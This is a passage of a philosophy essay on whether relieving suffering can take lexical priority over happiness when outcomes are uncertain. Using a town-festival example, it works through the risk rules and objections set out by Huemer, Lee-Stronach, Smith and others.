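So a duty can have a threshold even if value has none, as long as we accept that people are sometimes obliged to bring about the worse outcome. This would not satisfy Wolf, who wants relief from misery to come first in the ranking of outcomes as well. If only our duties have a threshold, an onlooker who can't affect what happens should hope the agony goes unrelieved whenever relieving it would prevent enough happiness.

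## A small chance of causing misery

So far, every agent has known what each option would lead to, but in practice people are uncertain. Suppose a town council can hold a summer festival that would delight 5,000 people. The council's evidence gives a small probability p that the festival will leave someone in lasting misery, perhaps because a stage light falls on her. Her misery would be severe enough to take priority even on the lexical threshold view.

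If the council knew that this would happen, and that nobody would suffer if it cancelled the festival, anyone who gives lexical priority to reducing suffering would want it to cancel. But it doesn't follow that the council must cancel when p is 0.0006. As Chad Lee-Stronach points out in *Morality, Uncertainty*, a view about acts whose results are known implies nothing, strictly speaking, about acts whose results are uncertain, so a defender of lexical priority needs a further rule for risk.

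### Three rules for one festival

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three such rules and rejects them all.

Under what he calls the Zero Risk Tolerance View, the council must cancel if p is above zero, however much joy the festival would bring. But almost any act has some chance of almost any result. A dinner party could give a guest food poisoning, and a drive to the beach could kill a child. The view therefore forbids almost every pleasant act.

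Under the Maximal Risk Tolerance View, the council must cancel only if p is exactly 1. Even if p were 0.99, enough joy could justify the festival. Since hardly anything is certain, the priority of suffering would almost never apply outside thought experiments like Wolf's, where we can stipulate the results.

The Risk Threshold View looks more sensible. Enough joy can justify the festival if p is below some threshold t, but no amount can if p is above it. The threshold is on probability, not on how bad the suffering is. Suppose t is 0.001, and the town is considering two festivals, each with an independent 0.0006 chance of leaving someone in misery. The council may hold either festival, because 0.0006 is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one of them ends in misery is 1 − 0.9994², or about 0.0012, so the council may not hold both.

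This violates a principle that Huemer calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases in which one act changes the effects of the other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. The principle applies to the festivals, since holding one in June doesn't make the August festival more dangerous.

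Huemer's main example is criminal justice. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If courts had to be certain of guilt, they could never punish anyone, but without that requirement the system is virtually certain to punish some innocent people. Huemer imagines very cautious courts that convict only when the probability of innocence is less than a thousandth of t. Over millions of trials, their chance of punishing at least one innocent person would still almost certainly exceed t. Similarly, if a festival had only a one-in-a-million chance of leaving someone in misery, a million such festivals would together have a 63% chance of doing so.

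Huemer credits earlier versions of the argument to several authors, including Jackson and Smith (2006). *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* describes a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is endangering them on purpose. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill the innocent must decide how likely his innocence has to be for shooting him to be wrong.

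A duty to relieve suffering also leads to the reverse problem. Suppose the council could cancel the June festival and spend the money on a treatment with a 0.0006 chance of curing a miserable patient. It could do the same with the August festival for another patient. Neither chance reaches t, so if the festivals would bring enough joy, it would be a mistake to cancel either. But together the two treatments have about a 0.0012 chance of curing someone, which exceeds t, so the council should cancel both. This violates a companion principle, Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right, which Huemer illustrates with gifts to two struggling artists, either of whom might produce a masterpiece.

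### Counting risks together

The council could try to avoid the conflict by applying t to its whole series of festivals. The June festival would then use up 0.0006 of the allowance, leaving too little for August. Huemer attributes roughly this reply to Patrick Hawley.

On this approach, the council may hold only one festival, ever. We also need to know whose festivals count. If other towns' festivals count, one in the next valley in May could make it wrong to hold one here in June. If they don't, a thousand towns may hold one festival each, with a 45% chance that at least one ends in misery, but no town may hold two. Huemer notes the same oddity about juries, since a jury that had already convicted someone who might be innocent would need stronger evidence to convict the next defendant.

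Another reply limits the risk each person may face. Huemer takes this to be the view of Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). If all 5,000 visitors run the same risk, each has only a 0.00000012 chance of becoming the victim. A visitor would have to attend more than 8,000 festivals before their own risk exceeded t, so this limit would let the town hold as many festivals as anyone could want.

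A limit on the risk to each person can permit a much worse act if its risk is spread over many people. In one of Huemer's examples, a soldier can end a war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% per person, he must destroy the city rather than shoot the man. Likewise, our council could hold a festival certain to leave ten of its 100,000 visitors in misery, as long as chance determined which ten, but it could not hold one with a 0.0011 chance of injuring its only acrobat.

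A limit on individual risk fits naturally into a theory of rights, because each person can object to the risk that others impose on her. It fits much less well with a duty to reduce suffering, because ten miserable people suffer just as much whether or not anyone could have predicted who they would be.

Saying that the council doesn't intend to hurt anyone doesn't help either. Some defenders of absolute prohibitions appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which forbids harming innocent people intentionally but can allow harm as a foreseen side effect. Huemer replies that we would still need to decide how likely a person's innocence must be for intentionally harming him to be forbidden. For Popper and Wolf, the doctrine is irrelevant, because they think we should help those in misery whether or not anyone intended it.

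### When cancelling is risky too

A court that punishes nobody can be certain that it will not punish an innocent person. Someone with a duty to reduce suffering has no such safe option. If the council cancels the festival, some people will drive to a more distant one, and one of them may crash. A lonely widower who would have met someone at the dance may fall into despair. If any chance of misery made an act wrong, it would be wrong both to hold the festival and to cancel it.

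Lee-Stronach distinguishes theories that prohibit an act for what it is like in itself from theories that prohibit it for how it compares with the alternatives. In his thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), he imagines a person who must play Russian roulette on someone else with either five bullets or six. Both options are terrible, but she should use five. A duty to reduce suffering is naturally comparative in this way. When every option is risky, the obvious rule is to minimise *expected* suffering, which is the sum of each possible amount of suffering multiplied by its probability.

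If E(S) is the expected suffering and E(H) the expected happiness, the lexical rule for choices under risk becomes:

Act 1 is better than act 2 if E(S₁) < E(S₂), or if E(S₁) = E(S₂) and E(H₁) > E(H₂).

Lee-Stronach calls a rule of this form Lexicographic Moral Value. It works better than giving misery infinite disvalue, which many critics assume a lexical view must do. If misery had infinite disvalue, any chance of it would be infinitely bad too, so a festival with a 60% chance of causing misery would be no worse than one with a 0.06% chance. The two-part rule lets the council distinguish between them.

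However, the rule requires more measurement than the original lexical ranking. To compare a small chance of misery with a larger chance of a headache, we need to know roughly how many times worse the misery is.

Suppose the misery amounts to 500 units, and the risk of it if the festival goes ahead is again 0.0006. The table shows how the council's duty depends on the risk of the same misery if the council cancels the festival.

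| Risk of misery if the council cancels | E(S) if it cancels | E(S) if it holds the festival | What the council must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Cancel |
| 0.0006 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Depends on happiness |
| 0.0007 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Hold the festival |

The visitors' delight affects the council's decision only in the middle row. The council must cancel the festival in the top row even if it would be the happiest day of 5,000 people's lives, and must hold it in the bottom row even if nobody would enjoy it.

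An exact tie like the one in the middle row almost never occurs. If mild suffering counts too, a one-in-a-million chance that a visitor pricks her thumb is enough to break it. Distant effects also make ties less likely. The festival will change who meets, who marries and which children are born, and different people will suffer different amounts over their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses such effects under the name "cluelessness", the problem that even mundane choices have many long-term consequences we seem unable to foresee. The council may have no idea which option leads to less suffering overall, but its best estimates are very unlikely to be exactly equal.

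This largely removes the practical difference between the lexical ranking of duties and the obligation-beneficence split. The two differ only when no suffering is at stake, which under uncertainty means that all the options have exactly the same expected suffering. In practice, the council will nearly always have a duty either to hold the festival or to cancel it, and the delight won't help determine which.

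The rule does handle repetition well. If one festival increases expected suffering by 0.05 units, ten thousand increase it by 500, so the council must cancel them whether it judges them separately or together. The drawback is that happiness hardly ever affects a decision, although it still has value on the lexical view.

Wolf could soften the rule by recognizing a right to take risks for one's own fun. But this would justify only the risks to people who chose to go to the festival. It wouldn't justify the risk to a cyclist who had no interest in the festival and got hit by a visitor driving home.

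### Ignoring very small chances

A common remedy is to ignore very improbable outcomes, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls "discounting". If the council ignores the chance of misery whether it holds or cancels the festival, expected misery is zero either way, and the council can decide on the basis of happiness. This works only if misery alone has priority, as on the lexical threshold view. If preventing a blister also takes precedence over joy, the council can't ignore blisters, because some of the 5,000 visitors will almost certainly get one.

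*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2017) uses decision theory to defend lexical priorities, and Lee-Stronach's thesis includes a version of the argument. He imagines an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. A higher limit would please passengers, but careless pedestrians might die. The official gives public safety lexical priority over passengers' pleasure. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.001 chance of a result that counts as −1,000 for safety, so the expected value for safety is −1. If she leaves it alone, there is a 0.45 chance of a result that counts as −2, so the expected value is −0.9. Unless she ignores the small chance, she must leave the limit alone, however many passengers would be pleased.

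Lee-Stronach lets her ignore a possibility if it is sufficiently less likely than the most likely one. His example sets the cut-off at odds of 1 to 99. She therefore ignores the 0.001 chance, adjusts the remaining probabilities and raises the limit.

He doesn't think there is a single correct cut-off for every decision. In each kind of situation, people should use the one that would produce the best expected results if they followed it as a rule, given their limited time, information and judgement. An official who tried to investigate every far-fetched danger might overlook a more serious one. But the results that matter are mainly those for safety, and passengers' pleasure can only break ties between equally safe cut-offs. By this standard, it is hard to see why the official should ignore a risk she has already measured, since in the example this leads her to choose the option with the worse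 expected result for safety. Likewise, our council knows that p is 0.0006, so it may ignore this chance only if paying attention to such risks would itself lead to more misery. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that agents who could handle tiny probabilities well would face the original problem again.

With many festivals, whether the council ignores the risk of misery depends on how it describes the possibilities. Suppose it ignores any possibility less than a thousandth as likely as the most likely one. It could treat each combination of accidents as a separate possibility (only the June festival ends badly, only the August one does, both do, and so on), or it could simply ask whether anyone will end up in misery.

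| Festivals | Chance that none ends in misery | Every combination separate | One question about misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.94% | Ignore the risk | Ignore the risk |
| 2 | 99.88% | Ignore the risk | Count the risk |
| 1,000 | 55% | Ignore the risk | Count the risk |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | Ignore the risk | Count the risk |

If the council treats each combination of accidents as a separate outcome, it can ignore the risk no matter how many festivals it holds. With 10,000 festivals, the chance that all of them go well is only one in 400. But this is still much more likely than any particular combination of accidents, so the council treats it as certain that all the festivals will go well.

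Lee-Stronach says that a lexical priority doesn't settle which description to use, so the rest of the moral theory must. Someone worried about unfair burdens may want to know which people are at risk, while someone worried about a nuclear disaster may only care whether one happens. A duty to minimise misery seems to require a description that doesn't identify the people at risk, since it makes no difference who is miserable. The council will then count the risk of two festivals but not of one. It must also decide how far ahead to look. If it considers only this summer, it may approve a festival every year for a thousand years. It can't ignore the risk if it considers all thousand years together, but then it is back to minimising expected suffering.

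### A ceiling on the value of joy

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend the claim that saving a life always comes before preventing any number of mild headaches. They argue that someone who accepts it can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory, without infinite values. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* explains that in their model each further headache adds less disvalue than the last, so the total never reaches the disvalue of a death. Lee-Stronach develops the approach in his thesis.

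We can apply it to the festivals by putting a ceiling on the value of joy. Let one person's misery count for −10, and let the joy of n festivals be worth 10 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), which approaches 10 but never reaches it. If someone were certain to end up in misery, no number of festivals could justify it. But a 0.0006 chance of misery counts for only −0.006, and one festival's joy is worth 5, so the council may hold the festival without having to ignore any risk, however small.

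The second festival adds 2.5, the third 1.25, and so on. The tenth adds about 0.0098, which is still more than 0.006. The eleventh adds only 0.0049, so the council must cancel it, even though its visitors would have just as much fun as those at the first. Smith objects to this feature because it values some people's well-being more than others'.

The alternative is to start from zero each time, so that every festival's joy is worth 5. The council may then hold all 10,000, although it should expect about six people to end up in misery. The value of a festival would also depend on how we divide it. If a festival lasts ten evenings, its joy is worth 5 as a single event, but about 6.7 if we count each evening separately. Lee-Stronach similarly points out that if each donation to charity started from zero, giving $1,000 in instalments would be better than giving it all at once, even if the effects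 were the same.

He proposes that we count acts together when they affect people whose claims on us compete. If the same frail man is in danger at every festival, we repeatedly put other people's fun before his safety, and the value of their fun should keep falling. If a different person is in danger each time, the count restarts at each festival. But for someone who only wants less misery, ten risks to one person are no better or worse than one risk to each of ten people, even though it does seem unfair to keep exposing the same man to danger.

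This approach also has trouble with strict lexical priority, because the ceiling on the value of joy has to be lower than the disvalue of the slightest pain. If pains can be as slight as we like, no ceiling above zero is low enough. The approach therefore works better when misery has priority over happiness but slight pains do not. Even then, it only rules out trading misery for happiness when the misery is certain. Lee-Stronach says that people may trade a chance of the more important thing for a chance of the less important one. Since almost every real choice involves only chances, a council using this model would hardly ever treat misery as having absolute priority.

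In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach explains why good results might lose value in this way. He thinks the value of doing good can depend on not wronging anyone. If we torture a child to make a society happy, our generosity to everyone else has little or no moral worth. This is plausible for torture but less plausible for a council that takes reasonable care, because holding a festival with a slight risk doesn't show disrespect for the unlucky visitor. Wolf would also struggle to say that the other visitors' joy has lost its value, since he thinks happiness is clearly good for the people who enjoy it.

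### Improbable or abnormal

Smith prefers to keep two separate scales and ignore some risks. As in Mogensen's example of excellent and lousy lives, each outcome gets two numbers, and the second only breaks ties. A death might be (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). Unless we ignore some risks, we could never justify driving to the pharmacy for a friend's headache, because the drive has a tiny chance of killing someone. Smith thinks we may sometimes ignore this chance, and not only to save time. Even for an ideal reasoner, the value of curing a headache would never affect the decision if every drive were treated as a matter of life and death.

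He then shows that ignoring *improbable* outcomes causes problems. His example uses poisoned pills, but we can use fireworks. Suppose the council opens its festival with a firework picked at random from a stock of 10,000, of which 20 are faulty and would leave someone in misery. The chance of picking a faulty one is 0.002, which is above our threshold of 0.001. But if we treat each faulty firework as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only 0.0001, so the council may ignore all 20. It may also ignore each of the 9,980 good fireworks for the same reason, which leaves it with no outcomes to use in its calculation. A cut-off based on odds, like Lee-Stronach's, always leaves at least one outcome, but Smith proves that finer descriptions can still change which outcomes we ignore, as happened with the combinations of accidents.

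Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently *abnormal*, meaning that they would require a special explanation. If a light falls even though engineers have inspected the stage, there must be an unusual cause, such as a hidden crack in a bolt. The council may ignore this possibility. But if it picks a firework at random from a stock that it knows includes faulty ones, picking a faulty one would require no special explanation. The council must not ignore that possibility, even if only one firework in a billion is faulty.

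Two festivals with the same probability of misery can therefore get different verdicts. This has some appeal, since knowingly using a mixed stock of fireworks seems more reckless than trusting an inspected stage. But many ordinary dangers are more like the fireworks. When thousands of people crowd together, one of them catching a serious infection needs no special explanation. If the infection could leave her in misery, the council can't ignore the risk, and we are again close to the rule that forbids almost every pleasant act.

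Repetition causes the opposite problem. In Smith's model, "either A or B happens" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. If an accident at the June festival and an accident at the August festival are equally abnormal, then an accident at one or the other is no less abnormal. So if the council may ignore the risk of each festival, it may also ignore their combined risk, which avoids the conflict with Huemer's principle. But the same is true of 10,000 festivals, so the council could ignore the possibility of misery even though its probability is 99.75%.

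Smith calls it "troubling" that his model can classify a very probable outcome as ignorable. He suggests that we could be stricter about what to ignore when more is at stake. He also says only that people *may* ignore such outcomes, so the council could count them and cancel. However, if the council becomes stricter because it is planning so many festivals, it may hold any one of them but not all, and the original conflict returns.

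### Weighing a chance of misery

Huemer thinks the simplest solution is to give up lexical priority. If we have a reason of finite weight W against an act that is certain to cause misery, then we have a reason of weight p × W against an act that has a probability p of causing it. We measure W by the amount of happiness needed to outweigh the misery.

Suppose W is a million units, and each of the 5,000 visitors gains one unit of happiness. The risk counts for 0.0006 × 1,000,000 = 600 units and the joy for 5,000, so the council should hold the festival. It should cancel if p is above 0.005. The council can also use this method to decide on safety measures. If stronger bolts would halve the risk, they are worth fitting as long as doing so reduces the town's happiness by less than 300 units. With 10,000 festivals, the risk counts for 6 million units and the joy for 50 million, so the festivals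 should still go ahead. If cancelling also has risks, the council can weigh them in the same way.

On Huemer's view, though, 200 festivals' worth of joy would equal W, and any more could justify *knowingly* leaving someone in misery. Huemer asks what evidence supports an absolute priority over a very strong but finite one. Wolf can point to his conviction about the six billion, which, as we saw, any finite weight would contradict in some version of the case.

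Huemer can reply that people organize town festivals knowing that over the years a few will end terribly, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. A defender of lexical priority could say that festivals are justified because they prevent more misery than they cause, for example by relieving loneliness. This may be true of festivals, but people don't usually check whether a pleasure prevents more misery than it causes before deciding that it is worth a small risk.

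Another defence is to let people's own happiness outweigh risks to themselves. Each visitor to the festival gets a unit of joy in return for a 0.00000012 chance of misery, which counts for only 0.12 units if W is a million, so each has good reason to accept. We could then approve of the festival, and of any number of others, without saying that one person's joy can make up for another person's misery. This departs from the strict lexical view, because a visitor's chance of happiness outweighs her own chance of misery. It also doesn't protect the cyclist, who gets none of the joy, so we would still have to decide how much risk others may impose on him. But it distinguishes the festival from Wolf's Policy B, under which the six billion miserable people have no chance of sharing in the happiness.
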